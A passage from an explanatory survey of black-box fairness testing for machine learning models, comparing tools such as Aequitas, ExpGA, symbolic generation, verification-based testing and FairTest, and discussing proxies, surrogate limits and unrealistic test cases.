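In the loan program with ten savings brackets, a search's hit rate can be far higher than the prevalence. Race matters in three brackets, so the prevalence is 30%. A search that starts in bracket 5 and changes only the years in the job will find a discriminatory instance every time, so its hit rate is 100%. The hit rate would still be 100% if race mattered only in bracket 5 and the prevalence were 10%.

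Hit rates can even rank models in the wrong order. The Fair SVM had twice the hit rate of the random forest (70.32% against 34.98%), but the random forest had more than twice the prevalence (8.84% against 3.86%). A bank that chose the random forest for its lower hit rate would get the model in which gender changes more decisions. The Fair SVM scored higher than the ordinary SVM on both measures, with nearly 12 times the prevalence. The gender-aware decision tree that Themis tested had a similar problem.

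A tester who runs Aequitas doesn't need a second tool to estimate the prevalence of discriminatory inputs. The global search samples inputs uniformly, so the share that become seeds is a valid estimate, with the usual margin of error for a random sample. Udeshi and colleagues instead made a separate estimate by drawing batches of inputs and averaging the share of discriminatory instances in each. In one example, the average settled after 400 batches of 1,000. Averaging equal-sized batches gives the same estimate as pooling all 400,000 draws.

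The number of discriminatory inputs found can also be misleading. Udeshi and colleagues list the input domain of all six models as 10⁶. If this means a million possible inputs, about 38,600 of them are discriminatory for the Fair SVM. Yet the fully directed search generated 357,375 inputs, of which 70.32%, or about 251,000, were discriminatory. Either the input space was much larger than listed or the count includes repeats. A larger space seems more likely, since thirteen attributes with only three values each would give 1.6 million combinations.

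### ExpGA: seeds from explanations, variation by genetic algorithm

*Explanation-Guided Fairness Testing through Genetic Algorithm* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced ExpGA, which changes both phases of the search. It takes its seeds from existing records instead of random draws, then combines and alters them with a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on natural selection.

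ExpGA chooses its seeds with LIME, a tool that explains individual model decisions. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an applicant, runs the model on them and fits a linear model to the outputs. The linear model's weights show how much each attribute mattered to the decision. ExpGA keeps the applicant as a seed if the protected attribute ranks high enough by weight, even if the applicant is not a discriminatory instance.

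Fan and colleagues set the cut-off separately for each dataset so that about a fifth of the records qualified. On the census data, the cut-off was a rank of about 7 out of 13 attributes, so the protected attribute ranked in the lower half in most records.

The seeds form the first population, and ExpGA repeats the following steps.

1. It gives each applicant a *fitness* score, the difference between the model's predicted probabilities for two versions of her with different protected values.
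2. It draws a new population of the same size, choosing applicants with probability proportional to their fitness.
3. It pairs up applicants and lets most pairs swap a run of attributes, such as occupation and years of education. This is the *crossover*.
4. It gives each unprotected attribute a 5% chance of changing to a similar value, which is the *mutation*.
5. It runs a paired test on every applicant and records any new discriminatory instances.

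Suppose a model approves anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 50%. One applicant gets 95% as green and 60% as purple, so her fitness is 0.35, although the model approves both versions. Another gets 51% as green and 49% as purple, so he is a discriminatory instance, but his fitness is only 0.02. The first applicant is therefore 17.5 times as likely to enter the next population. This makes sense if the aim is to find new cases, because race has a large effect on her prediction, and a change that lowers both probabilities, such as smaller savings, may put them on opposite sides of the cut-off.

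ExpGA uses fitness to identify which ordinary applicants are promising, information that Aequitas doesn't use when it tests a classifier's final decisions. But this requires a model that returns probabilities. If a website answered only "approve" or "deny", every discriminatory instance would have a fitness of 1 and everybody else a fitness of 0, so the genetic algorithm could build on known cases but would have no guidance towards the first one. Fan and colleagues also assume that the tester has the model's training data, which counts as white-box access in the broad sense. A tester without it could try starting from other realistic records.

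In their main experiment, Fan and colleagues ran ExpGA for an hour on each combination of three types of model, three datasets and the relevant protected attributes, and averaged the results over 30 runs. The hit rate averaged about 49%, and ExpGA took about 0.2 seconds to find each discriminatory instance. The table compares the results of ExpGA and Aequitas for the neural network.

| Data and protected attribute | Cases found by ExpGA | ExpGA hit rate | Cases found by Aequitas | Aequitas hit rate |
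|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, gender | 141,049 | 28.70% | 1,797 | 2.10% |
| Census, age | 29,467 | 67.79% | 1,107 | 9.04% |
| Census, race | 30,171 | 33.41% | 551 | 2.50% |
| German credit, gender | 65,009 | 23.12% | 1,596 | 4.19% |
| German credit, age | 34,048 | 73.44% | 5,146 | 43.77% |
| Bank marketing, age | 27,099 | 57.90% | 2,915 | 19.68% |

ExpGA's advantage over Aequitas was smaller in some other experiments. For an SVM trained on the credit data, with age as the protected attribute, ExpGA found 9,377 cases and Aequitas 8,419. ExpGA also did worse on models that classify film reviews as positive or negative, with hit rates between 1.5% and 5.7%. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the smaller number of possible changes, since replacing a word with anything but a synonym would change the sentence's meaning.

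When random exploration from the same seeds replaced the genetic algorithm, the hit rate never exceeded 6% and each case took six times as long to find. This is good evidence for the genetic algorithm, but it doesn't show how much the LIME explanations contribute. *One Size Fits All* (2026) suggests that LIME is dispensable. It describes ChiGA, which ranks the attributes once for the whole dataset with a chi-squared test, a standard test of whether two variables are related. This avoids the extra model runs that LIME needs for every record.

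The ExpGA experiments also show how much a hit rate can vary when the prevalence doesn't. On the bank marketing data, ExpGA's hit rate on the same model was 57.90% after one hour and above 68% after two. Results for Aequitas also differ between papers. Udeshi and colleagues reported a hit rate of 34.98% for a random forest trained on census data and tested for gender discrimination, while Fan and colleagues got 2.13% in the same kind of test with a forest they trained themselves. The forests may have differed in prevalence, and the tool's settings and starting points may also have differed. The hit rates alone aren't enough to tell which of these differences explains the gap.

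### Later changes to black-box search

Several tools improve the choice of starting points. Perez Morales, Kitamura and Takada (2021) point out in *Coverage-Guided Fairness Testing* that random search gives different results on each run. Their method uses combinatorial testing, which selects a small set of inputs that together cover the combinations of values for a few attributes at a time. Mamman and colleagues describe KOSEI, a tool that keeps the two phases of Aequitas but changes the unprotected attributes in sequence, so it has no probabilities to adjust.

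Quan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Global Search*, asked whether a tester should divide a fixed number of local steps among a few seeds or many. They gave three existing tools 100,000 steps each. With 500 seeds and 200 steps per seed, the tools found 56% to 61% more cases than with 100 seeds and 1,000 steps per seed. The comparison leaves out the effort of finding the extra seeds, which may exceed that of the local search when discrimination is rare.

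Their own tool, GRFT, therefore uses a genetic algorithm to find seeds, followed by a simple random local search. When a step fails to produce a discriminatory instance, GRFT returns to the last one it found. In the loan example, it would go back from bracket 7 to bracket 6 instead of continuing outside the discriminatory range. On ordinary neural networks, it found 358,843 discriminatory instances on average, compared with 13,827 for ExpGA. *MAFT* (2024) instead estimates the search direction from the model's outputs.

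Finding many discriminatory cases is less useful if they are all alike. Guo, Zhao and Song (2025) argue in *Cobweb* that searching around seeds covers too little of the input space. Their genetic algorithm rewards inputs in sparsely tested regions as well as inputs that reveal discrimination. With the same number of model runs, Cobweb was about 1.6 times as effective as earlier tools, and its cases were more diverse by three measures. Small changes to a seed can also add up to an applicant who could not exist. To address this, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Imitator*, train a generative model to produce realistic applicants and search among those close to the decision boundary.

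Du and Chen criticise existing tools for treating all unprotected attributes as equally important. Their method, CausalFT, uses the training data to find the unprotected attribute with the strongest causal link to the protected one. For age in the census data, this could plausibly be marital status. CausalFT then excludes both attributes from an existing tool's random changes. It improved the results in 1,209 of 1,296 comparisons, but it also loosens the definition of discrimination. Two people who differ in both age and marital status can still count as a discriminatory pair, so in some of the cases it finds, age alone may not change the decision.

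In *Approximation-guided Fairness Testing through Discriminatory Space Analysis*, Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2024) fit decision trees to the model's answers and generate test inputs from the paths through those trees, rather than searching around seeds. They report that this method was 3.42 times as efficient as ExpGA.

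## Generating tests from approximate decision paths: symbolic execution

Random testing and local search both run the program many times on applicants it handles in the same way. If a loan program rejects everyone with low savings before it considers anything else, testing more of them after the first adds no information. Symbolic execution, an older technique for testing ordinary software, avoids such repeats. It works out which conditions led to an output, then picks an input that breaks one of them. Symbolic generation (SG) adapts the technique to models that have no readable code. Agarwal, Lohia and colleagues described the method in a 2018 IBM Research preprint, *Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models*, a year before the conference paper.

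### A program with two branches

The preprint explains symbolic execution with a short program that takes two numbers, *x* and *y*. If their sum is positive, the program subtracts *y* from *x*. Otherwise, it adds 2*y* to *x*. It then returns 1 if the result is positive and 0 if not.

The program branches twice, so there are four paths through it. The testing tool runs the program on ordinary numbers and records each branch condition in terms of *x* and *y*. With *x* = 2 and *y* = 3, the conditions are *x* + *y* > 0 and *x* − *y* ≤ 0. The tool keeps the first condition, negates the second and passes both to an *SMT solver*, which finds values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic constraints or shows that none exist. Any values the solver finds become the next input.

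| Run | Input | Conditions on the path | Output | Condition to negate next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *x* = 2, *y* = 3 | *x* + *y* > 0, *x* − *y* ≤ 0 | 0 | second |
| 2 | *x* = 3, *y* = 2 | *x* + *y* > 0, *x* − *y* > 0 | 1 | first |
| 3 | *x* = −2, *y* = 1 | *x* + *y* ≤ 0, *x* + 2*y* ≤ 0 | 0 | second |
| 4 | *x* = −2, *y* = 2 | *x* + *y* ≤ 0, *x* + 2*y* > 0 | 1 | none left |

After run 2, the tool drops the second condition when it negates the first, because that condition belonged to the branch it is leaving.

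Four runs cover all four paths. If a tester instead drew whole numbers between −100 and 100 at random, only about one input in 16 would take the last path. But the number of paths can double with every branch, so a program with 30 branches in a row may have more than a billion, and a tool then has to choose which to try first. The tool also has to read the conditions from the program's code, which a tester with black-box access doesn't have.

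### How SG gets a path without code

SG builds an approximate path with LIME, the explanation tool that ExpGA uses to choose its seeds. LIME normally fits a linear model to the system's outputs for altered copies of an applicant, but SG fits a small decision tree instead. It then follows the applicant's path through the tree and treats the conditions along it like branch conditions in a program.

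The tree is a *surrogate model*, a simple model fitted to the outputs of the system under test, and is meant to be accurate only near one applicant. Agarwal and colleagues list several ways its paths differ from real ones. The tree's paths are approximate and leave out conditions that don't affect the decision, which reduces the number of tests needed. Each condition also has a confidence value, which SG treats as a sign of how much the decision depends on it. The paths aren't repeatable, because a second run of LIME on the same applicant may produce different conditions. SG keeps a list of the sets of conditions it has tried and skips any that recur.

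SG starts its search from training records, which it sorts into four clusters of similar people. It takes one record from each cluster in turn, so that a short test doesn't use all its test cases on one kind of applicant. For every applicant it examines, SG runs a paired test with all the other protected values, then uses the applicant's decision path to generate new ones.

In the *undirected search*, SG works down the path from the top and negates one condition at a time. It keeps the conditions above the negated one, drops those below it, and stops at the first condition with a confidence under 0.3. Negating an important condition should lead to a different part of the model.

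The *directed search* begins only after the paired test finds a discriminatory instance. SG then negates a condition with a confidence under 0.2 and keeps the rest. The reasoning is that changing a condition with little effect on the decision can leave the effect of race intact.

Both searches skip conditions on protected attributes. All the new applicants go into one queue with the training records. Applicants from the directed search come first, then the training records, then applicants from the undirected search.

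### One toggle on the loan program

The loan program from the Aequitas example approves everyone in savings bracket 7 or higher and rejects everyone below bracket 4. In between, it approves only green applicants. Suppose SG starts with a purple applicant in bracket 8. Her path has a single condition, savings ≥ 7, which has high confidence.

The undirected search negates this condition and asks the solver for an applicant with savings below 7. Brackets 0 to 6 all qualify, and the solver has no reason to prefer the three in which race matters. Say it returns a purple applicant with savings of 5 and two years in her job. The program rejects her and approves her green counterpart, so SG has its first discriminatory instance. It fits a new tree around her, which might give this path:

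| Condition | Confidence | Directed search | Undirected search |
|---|---|---|---|
| savings < 7 | 0.9 | keep | negate |
| savings ≥ 4 | 0.7 | keep | negate |
| race is purple | 0.8 | keep | pass over |
| years < 6 | 0.1 | negate | stop |

The directed search looks for a purple applicant with savings from 4 to 6 and at least six years in the job. Any such applicant will be another discriminatory instance. The undirected search looks for applicants with savings of 7 or more, then for applicants with savings below 4, and finds no discriminatory instances in either range.

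The program ignores years, so the condition on years is an accident of LIME's random copies. Negating it works so well for the same reason, but the developer may learn little from the new case. Aequitas drifts towards irrelevant attributes because changing them counts as a success, while SG's directed search selects them by design.

### What SG detects

SG records an applicant only if she fails a paired test on the real system. The tree and the solver only determine which applicants SG tests. A poor tree therefore wastes tests but doesn't produce false positives, and the cases SG finds are discriminatory instances in the same sense as those found by Themis and Aequitas.

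Some other papers describe the tool differently. The 2019 survey *Machine Learning Testing* says the tool's key idea is to use LIME to identify whether the factors behind a decision include protected attributes. *A Combinatorial Approach to Fairness Testing of Machine Learning Models* says LIME identifies the discrimination itself. Neither description fits the published algorithm, which would test for race even if race never appeared in a tree. The mistake is easy to make because the preprint illustrates LIME with a credit applicant whose age turns out to be important.

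SG doesn't check for correlations between protected attributes and other attributes, so it misses proxies, as any paired test does. If a program ignored race but rejected everyone from the south, SG would negate the condition on district, but every paired test would still pass. According to the survey, a different tool, by Tramèr and colleagues, looks for statistical associations between a protected attribute and the output.

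### The 2018 results

Agarwal and colleagues compared SG with Themis in 12 settings, each pairing a dataset with one protected attribute. They trained a logistic regression on each of eight datasets and limited each tool to about 1,000 tests. The table shows seven of the settings.

| Dataset and protected attribute | Themis: cases / tests | SG: cases / tests |
|---|---|---|
| Car rentals, gender | 198 / 680 | 801 / 1,000 |
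| German credit, gender | 166 / 999 | 598 / 1,000 |
| German credit, age | 90 / 999 | 359 / 1,000 |
| Adult income, sex | 1 / 990 | 462 / 1,000 |
| US executions, race | 2 / 999 | 6 / 1,000 |
| Bank marketing, age | 0 / 999 | 1 / 1,000 |
| Fraud detection, age | 3 / 999 | 0 / 656 |

Across all 12 settings, SG's hit rate averaged 30.3% and that of Themis 6.4%. The preprint's headline figure of "3.72 times more" successful tests means the same thing, that SG's rate was about 4.7 times that of Themis. But SG's hit rate was between 17.5% and 80.1% in eight settings and at most 3.1% in the other four.

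Themis did better than SG only on fraud detection. SG tested its training records without finding a discriminatory input, so its directed search never began. The preprint gives the number of tests as 656 in one place and 1,000 in another. Chance could explain the failure. If 0.3% of inputs are discriminatory, as the Themis result suggests, 1,000 random draws would miss all of them about 5% of the time, and 656 draws about 14%.

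In the comparison, Agarwal and colleagues noticed that Themis generated some applicants more than once. They called this unintended behaviour and changed the code to remove the duplicates. That is reasonable when the aim is to collect distinct cases, but the usual margin of error for an estimated rate assumes independent draws, which will sometimes repeat.

Each test also takes more than one run of the model. For an attribute with two values, Themis needs two runs per test, or about 2,000 runs for 1,000 tests. SG also needs to run the model on all of LIME's altered copies, and LIME's software makes 5,000 per applicant by default. At that setting, 1,000 tests take about five million runs, or 58 days on a website that answers once a second. The solver takes additional time. Fan and colleagues call SG inefficient on deep learning systems for this reason, and *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural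 Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (2021) classes it as a relatively heavy method.

### Where the gain comes from

The preprint also breaks down the cases by origin. Adding up the 12 settings gives these totals:

| Origin of the test | Tests | Discriminatory instances | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed search | 7,613 | 3,575 | 47.0% |
| Training records | 4,237 | 59 | 1.4% |
| Undirected search | 150 | 4 | 2.7% |
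| All | 12,000 | 3,638 | 30.3% |

The directed search found 98% of the cases. Like Aequitas, it looks for new cases close to known ones, so most of SG's advantage over Themis seems to come from searching locally. The undirected search, the part of SG that most resembles symbolic execution, hardly ran. It comes last in the queue and ran only on the US executions data, apparently because SG had used up the 877 distinct training records there.

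These totals could understate what path exploration can do, so it helps that Agarwal and colleagues also ran the tool in four settings with parts of it switched off. Without the directed search, the number of cases fell from 1,756 to 412, although SG also ran fewer tests in some settings. They then moved the undirected search to the front of the queue. On the German credit data, with age as the protected attribute, it found 18 cases in 999 tests, compared with 46 from 1,000 random inputs and 70 from 1,000 training records. It did much better on the car rental data, finding 179 cases in 228 tests, but training records produced cases there at about the same rate, with 394 in 500.

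The choice of model makes even this hard to interpret. A logistic regression compares a weighted total of the attributes with a cut-off. For a protected attribute with two values, its discriminatory instances therefore form a single band, like brackets 4 to 6 in the loan program. Exploring different paths should help when discrimination occurs in several separate regions, but these models have only one, while a random forest or a neural network may have many. The 2018 experiments therefore give good evidence for local search on a simple kind of model, but almost no evidence about whether path exploration is worth the effort.

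Training records matter less to SG than its design suggests. Starting from random inputs instead, SG found 1,673 cases in the same four settings, only 5% fewer than with training records. A tester without the training data would have found nearly as many cases, at least where discrimination was common enough to find a first case quickly from random inputs.

With both searches off, the records were discriminatory in 25% of tests on average, compared with 12% for random inputs, and their rate was higher in all four settings. In these settings, an estimate over all possible applicants would therefore have been too low for the people in the data.

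Quan and colleagues found that improving the global phase of existing tools, which looks for the first cases, helps more consistently than improving the local phase. This is compatible with SG's breakdown, despite the apparent conflict, because local search produces hundreds of cases only once it has a case to start from. Finding that first case is the main difficulty when discrimination is rare. On the bank marketing data, SG went through 984 training records and found one case.

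The preprint compares SG only with Themis, so it doesn't show whether SG's trees and solver beat the simple random steps of Aequitas. The conference version, *Black box fairness testing of machine learning models* (2019), calls the method "very effective" compared with the best-known systems. *MLCheck* (Sharma, Demir and colleagues, 2021) cites that paper as showing that SG outperformed both Themis and Aequitas. Even if SG clearly outperformed Aequitas, we wouldn't know which part of SG was responsible unless the comparison also counted the runs that LIME needs.

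### Asking a solver for a violation

SG fits a new tree around every applicant and uses the solver only to find someone who meets a list of conditions. *Verification-based testing* fits one surrogate to the whole system and uses the solver to find a discriminatory pair directly. *Automatic Fairness Testing of Machine Learning Models* (Sharma and Wehrheim, 2020) applied this method to fairness. MLCheck extends it to other properties, which the user writes in a small specification language.

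The method repeats four steps.

1. It runs the system on a set of inputs and fits a surrogate, such as a decision tree, to the answers.
2. It translates the surrogate into constraints and asks the solver for a violation. If *T* is the surrogate, *u* the unprotected attributes and *a* and *b* two protected values, the solver must find values for which *T*(*a*, *u*) ≠ *T*(*b*, *u*).
3. It runs the real system on both applicants. If their decisions differ, it records the pair.
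4. If they don't, it adds both applicants and their true decisions to the data and fits the surrogate again.

A decision tree is easy to translate because each path gives a range for every attribute and one decision. The solver only has to find two paths that end in different decisions and overlap in all the unprotected attributes. In a correct tree for the loan program, one path approves green applicants with savings from 4 to 6, and another rejects purple applicants in the same range. A green and a purple applicant with savings of 5 would therefore be a solution.

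Suppose instead that the first tree puts the boundary for green applicants at bracket 3. The solver might then return two applicants with savings of 3, one green and one purple. The real program rejects both, so the pair is a false alarm. Once these two results are added to the training data, the next tree is more likely to put the boundary at 4. The method thus uses some of its runs to improve the surrogate where the surrogate shows discrimination.

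Sharma and colleagues point out that SG uses only some of a tree's paths. A solver given the whole tree can combine any two paths, so it will find a violation if the tree contains one. But it returns one solution at a time, so a tester who wants more has to add constraints that rule out the earlier ones.

### Sampling the paths of a tree

AFT, the 2024 tool by Zhao and colleagues, samples paths from its decision trees instead of using a solver to find violations. Each path describes a region of applicants, so one path can supply many tests. Sampling also spreads the tests over different regions, whereas a solver may return a series of similar answers. AFT's test cases were 1.16 times as diverse as ExpGA's, a much smaller improvement than its gain in efficiency.

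The code in toda-lab's *AFT* includes Themis and two variants of verification-based testing for comparison. It covers logistic regressions, random forests, decision trees and neural networks, a wider range of models than the SG preprint. Each case in its output is a pair of rows giving two people's attributes and decisions. In an example from a logistic regression trained on census data, the people in each of the five pairs shown differ only in sex, and the same sex always gets the better decision. This happens because sex moves a logistic regression's total in the same direction for everyone, which also makes the model's exact group and causal scores for sex equal.

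The IBM group behind SG later adopted a surrogate for the whole model too. *Testing Framework for Black-box AI Models* (Aggarwal, Shaikh and colleagues, 2021) presents AITEST, which generates the same number of tests for each path of one decision tree. (The lead author is the same as for SG, but the preprint spells the name differently.) According to *Data Synthesis for Testing Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (2021), the TREPAN algorithm fits the tree to training records labelled with the model's predictions, and generates additional inputs where too few records reach a branch.

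AITEST's tests covered 50% more paths than random data and revealed individual discrimination on about 16% more paths than records set aside for testing. These are paths in the tree, though. If the model treats two kinds of applicant differently and the tree puts them on one path, a test suite can cover every path and still miss one kind.

### Why a surrogate can't show that a system is fair

When the solver proves that no violation exists, the proof covers only the surrogate. It extends to the real system only if the two agree on every possible input, which a tester with black-box access could confirm only by trying every input.

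The surrogate is most likely to be wrong about rare exceptions. A program might have many inputs, including 40 districts and ten savings brackets, and treat both races alike except that it rejects purple applicants in the top bracket from one particular district. These applicants make up one in 800 of all possible inputs, so a random sample of 1,000 contains one or two of them on average. A learning algorithm will usually treat one or two odd answers as noise and build a tree without the exception. The solver then correctly proves that the tree is fair. Using the same 1,000 runs for 500 random paired tests would have given a 71% chance of finding the exception.

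A tester can measure how often the surrogate and the system agree, but combining that measurement with a proof that the surrogate is fair limits the system's discrimination no more tightly than random paired testing does. Suppose the solver has proved a tree fair with respect to two races, and the tree then matches the system on 300 new random applicants. By the rule for clean samples, the tree and the system disagree on at most about 1% of inputs, with 95% confidence. Since the tree treats both members of every pair alike, the system can discriminate only in pairs where it disagrees with the tree about at least one member. Each disagreement can therefore account for two discriminatory instances, so the causal score is at most about 2%. The same 300 runs would also have been enough for 150 random paired tests, and if all 150 were clean, the upper limit would again be about 2%.

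Surrogates are still useful for finding violations, because the paired test on the real system removes the false alarms. A proof of fairness requires constraints taken from the system itself. For tree ensembles, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave the solver the model's own trees. PyFair, the tool in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025), runs symbolic execution on the real network. *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers* (2022) recommends proving fairness for the groups of people where the verifier can do so and testing for counterexamples among the rest.

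## Correlated attributes and unrealistic test cases

A paired test changes only the protected attribute, but attributes are correlated in real populations. The test therefore misses discrimination that operates through other attributes, and it can produce applicants who could not exist.

### A program that ignores race

For example, a loan program might ask for race, savings and district, but ignore race and approve anyone with high savings who lives in the north. Suppose 80% of purple applicants and 20% of green ones live in the south, and half the applicants of each race in each district have high savings.

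| | Green, real applicants | Purple, real applicants | Green, uniform draws | Purple, uniform draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live in the north | 80% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Live in the north with high savings (approved) | 40% | 10% | 25% | 25% |

Switching race never changes a decision, so the causal score is 0. Themis's group score is also 0 because Themis picks each attribute independently, which puts half of each race in the south. More draws would only bring the estimate closer to 0.

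Detecting the gap of 30 percentage points doesn't require a large sample of real applicants. With 100 applicants of each race, the 95% margin of error on the gap is about 11 points.

District is a proxy for race here. *Fighting the Fair Fight*, Singh's overview of black-box audits, gives the real example of redlining, which segregated American neighbourhoods by race, so a person's postcode and income can together reveal their race. Singh also distinguishes *disparate treatment*, in which the decision-maker takes race into account, from *disparate impact*, in which a rule that doesn't mention race still harms one group more. The race-blind program has only disparate impact, which paired tests can't detect.

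A tester could instead use the bank's real applicants to compute the apparent scores that Galhotra and colleagues define. The apparent group score would be 30%, and the apparent causal score would still be 0.

But a sample of real applicants can also hide discrimination. The first loan program rejected purple southerners with high savings. If the bank has no southern customers with high savings, the program's apparent causal score is 0, but it will still reject the first such customer who is purple. A tester therefore needs both kinds of sample.

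### Group gaps in real records

A gap in a sample of real people may be due to chance. Li, Park and Dao Duc (2026), in *Wasserstein Projection Distance for Fairness Testing of Regression Models*, developed a significance test for models that predict a number, such as a grade or a house price. It asks how far the records would have to move, at the least, for both groups to have the same average prediction, if nobody may change group. For a linear regression, their formula simplifies to

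*T* = *p*₀*p*₁ · (gap in average predictions)² / ‖ρ‖²

where *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the groups' shares of the sample and ρ is the list of the model's weights. Dividing by the weights converts a gap in predictions into a distance between inputs. The test then compares *T*, multiplied by the sample size, with the values that chance would produce if the true averages were equal.

The usual alternative is a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels many times and counts how often the gap is at least as large as the one observed. In simulations with linear regression, it took 36 seconds per experiment, compared with 2.7 for the new test. The permutation test was slightly better at detecting gaps in small samples, but it also raised more false alarms.

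Li and colleagues then trained six models to predict the final grades of secondary school students in Portugal, on a scale from 0 to 20. They removed gender from the inputs, so a paired test would have had no gender value to switch. No model had a significant gender gap in mathematics, but all six did in Portuguese, and five of them predicted higher average grades for girls, by 0.25 to 0.38 points.

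The sixth favoured boys by only 0.07 points, with a p-value of 0.01, so a statistically significant gap can be very small. The test would also flag a perfectly accurate model if girls really did get higher grades.

Gaps can also occur in a subgroup without being visible in the whole population. *FairTest* (Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2015) presented a tool that searches for such subgroups in records of users and the outputs they received. In one example, the office retailer Staples offered online discounts to customers who lived near a competitor's store. Low-income customers tended to live further away and paid more. An experiment with made-up rich and poor customers would have missed this unless their addresses reflected the link between income and location.

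The user tells FairTest which attributes are protected and which may define subgroups. FairTest then takes these steps:

1. It divides the records into a training part and a test part.
2. In the training part, it tries splitting people by each permitted attribute, such as state or job. It keeps the split whose subgroups have the strongest average association between the protected attribute and the output, then splits those subgroups in the same way. It stops when no split strengthens the association or the subgroups become too small.
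3. It measures each subgroup's association again in the test part and drops those that chance could explain. The more subgroups it checks, the stricter the standard.
4. It ranks the remaining subgroups by the strength of the association, leaving out any that are no worse than a larger group containing them.

The separate test data are essential because step 2 picks out strong associations and would find some by chance in any dataset.

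Tramèr and colleagues simulated Staples' pricing for customers drawn from US census data. In the test set of 494,436 people, the higher price went to 6% of those earning under $50,000 and 6% of those earning more. But among white Californians, the rates were 8% for the lower income group and 4% for the higher one, and among black men in New York they were 4% and 1%. The New York result is less certain because only 60 of the 2,198 men got the higher price.

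In another experiment, they planted ten gaps among about a million synthetic users, and FairTest reported no false ones. According to Singh, it could detect gaps of 5 percentage points in large subgroups, but in subgroups of a few hundred people the gap had to be about 30 points.

Users can also name *explanatory attributes*, which they consider legitimate reasons for a difference. In half of the records from Berkeley's 1973 graduate admissions, the university admitted 32% of women and 48% of men. With department as an explanatory attribute, FairTest found no significant overall gap. Only one department had a significant gap, admitting 85% of women and 63% of men.

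With the same option, FairTest would report no racial gap in the race-blind loan program if the user named district as an explanatory attribute, because the program approves half of each race in the north and nobody in the south. Overall, the bank would still approve 40% of green applicants and 10% of purple ones, a 30-point gap. FairTest users must decide for themselves whether district is a good reason to refuse a loan.

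### Which proxies a regulator should allow

Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, consider how a regulator could answer this question for a bank's lending system. In their scheme, the bank discloses the system's inputs and how it computes them, and lets the regulator run the system, but keeps the model secret. The bank can ask the regulator to *allow* an input that correlates with a protected attribute, as salary does with gender.

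A system is then fair if changing the protected attributes never changes the decision while the allowed inputs stay fixed. If the regulator has allowed only salary, gender may affect a loan decision through salary but not through any other input.

This test changes gender and any other inputs that the bank computes from it, so it is broader than an ordinary paired test. But it requires an alert regulator. Chockler and Halpern imagine a bank that converts salaries into an internal currency and uses the last digit to record gender, so that 87,325 becomes 87,320 for a man and 87,321 for a woman. The bank could then base every decision on gender while seeming to use only salary.

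Many proxies don't change when the tester changes the protected attribute. For example, a bank might use social media to find out which religious holidays an applicant celebrates. The holidays depend on the applicant's religion, but the bank's system treats them as a separate input, so changing the religion on the form doesn't affect them. The religion of an applicant's parents is also a good proxy, but the applicant's own religion doesn't cause it.

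The regulator therefore also has to check whether the inputs it hasn't allowed reveal anything about protected attributes beyond what the allowed ones reveal. In simplified form, the condition is

|Pr(*X* = *x* | *A* = *a*) − Pr(*X* = *x* | *A* = *a*, *Y* = *y*)| / sd(*X*) < ε

where *X* is a protected attribute, *A* the allowed inputs, *Y* the other inputs, sd(*X*) the standard deviation of *X*, and ε the regulator's tolerance.

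Suppose the race-blind program has equal numbers of green and purple applicants, and the regulator has allowed no inputs. A random applicant has a 50% chance of being purple, and a random southerner has an 80% chance. If race is coded as 0 or 1, its standard deviation is 0.5, so the left side equals (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.6, far above any strict tolerance. If the regulator allows district, the program passes, because savings are independent of race within a district.

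Checking inputs one at a time can miss proxies for a protected attribute such as gender. Suppose men and women are equally likely to own pets, but pet ownership is correlated with salary only among men. Pet ownership then helps predict gender only when combined with salary. Chockler and Halpern expect machine learning to make checking such combinations practical, but they worry that a bank with better methods than the regulator could find proxies that the regulator misses.

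They don't offer a rule for deciding which inputs to allow. They expect banks to argue from business necessity, as American employers do when defending a practice with disparate impact. A bank might show, for example, that it would have to stop lending if it couldn't consider salary.

Other cases are harder, such as when a state government prefers graduates of prestigious universities because they have done best in the past, although this disadvantages African-American applicants. Chockler and Halpern leave this case open and expect some groups to challenge such decisions in court.

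### Changing race together with its proxies

A tester can also change the proxies along with race. *Iterative Orthogonal Feature Projection for Diagnosing Bias in Black-Box Models* (2016) describes the method behind FairML, a toolbox that ranks a model's inputs by how much the output depends on them. To measure dependence on race, the method changes race and removes from every other attribute the part a linear formula could predict from race.

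Suppose the race-blind program codes north as 0 and south as 1. The average is 0.8 for purple applicants and 0.2 for green ones. Subtracting each group's average gives the following values:

| | Green | Purple |
|---|---|---|
| North | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| South | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Both groups now average zero, so the values are no longer correlated with race. But no district has the value −0.8, and a program that accepts only "north" or "south" couldn't process it. The method works better with numerical attributes such as income, although it can still create combinations that no real person has.

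FlipTest, another method in Singh's overview, maps each person to a counterpart in the other group and counts how many pairs get different decisions. If the two groups of loan applicants are the same size and each person has exactly one counterpart, at least 30% of the pairs must get different decisions, because the program approves 40% of one group and 10% of the other. However, many of these pairs differ in district as well as race, so the bank could object that they aren't comparable.

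### Applicants who could not exist

Drawing attributes independently can produce a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. If ages range from 20 to 69, years of work range from 0 to 49, and nobody starts work before 18, about 45% of independent draws give someone more years of work than their age allows.

Limits on single attributes exclude only some of these applicants. Du and Chen restrict each attribute to values that occur in the training data, such as ages 17 to 90 in the census data. This excludes the ten-year-old borrower that Xiao and colleagues give as an example of an unrealistic test case, but not the 20-year-old with 30 years of experience.

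To exclude impossible combinations, Du and Chen also require at least one member of each pair to be a real record. The unprotected attributes, which both members share, then come from a real person. But switching the protected attribute can still create an impossible combination. For example, changing only the age of a real 50-year-old with 30 years of experience can produce a 20-year-old with 30 years of experience. The census data include "husband" as a type of relationship, so switching only a husband's sex produces a female husband.

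Du and Chen set no such limits on protected attributes because the limits could discriminate. A rule against very young graduates, for example, would exclude gifted students. This is a fair reason to keep test cases that describe unusual people, but not ones that describe people who could not exist.

### More natural test cases: LIMI

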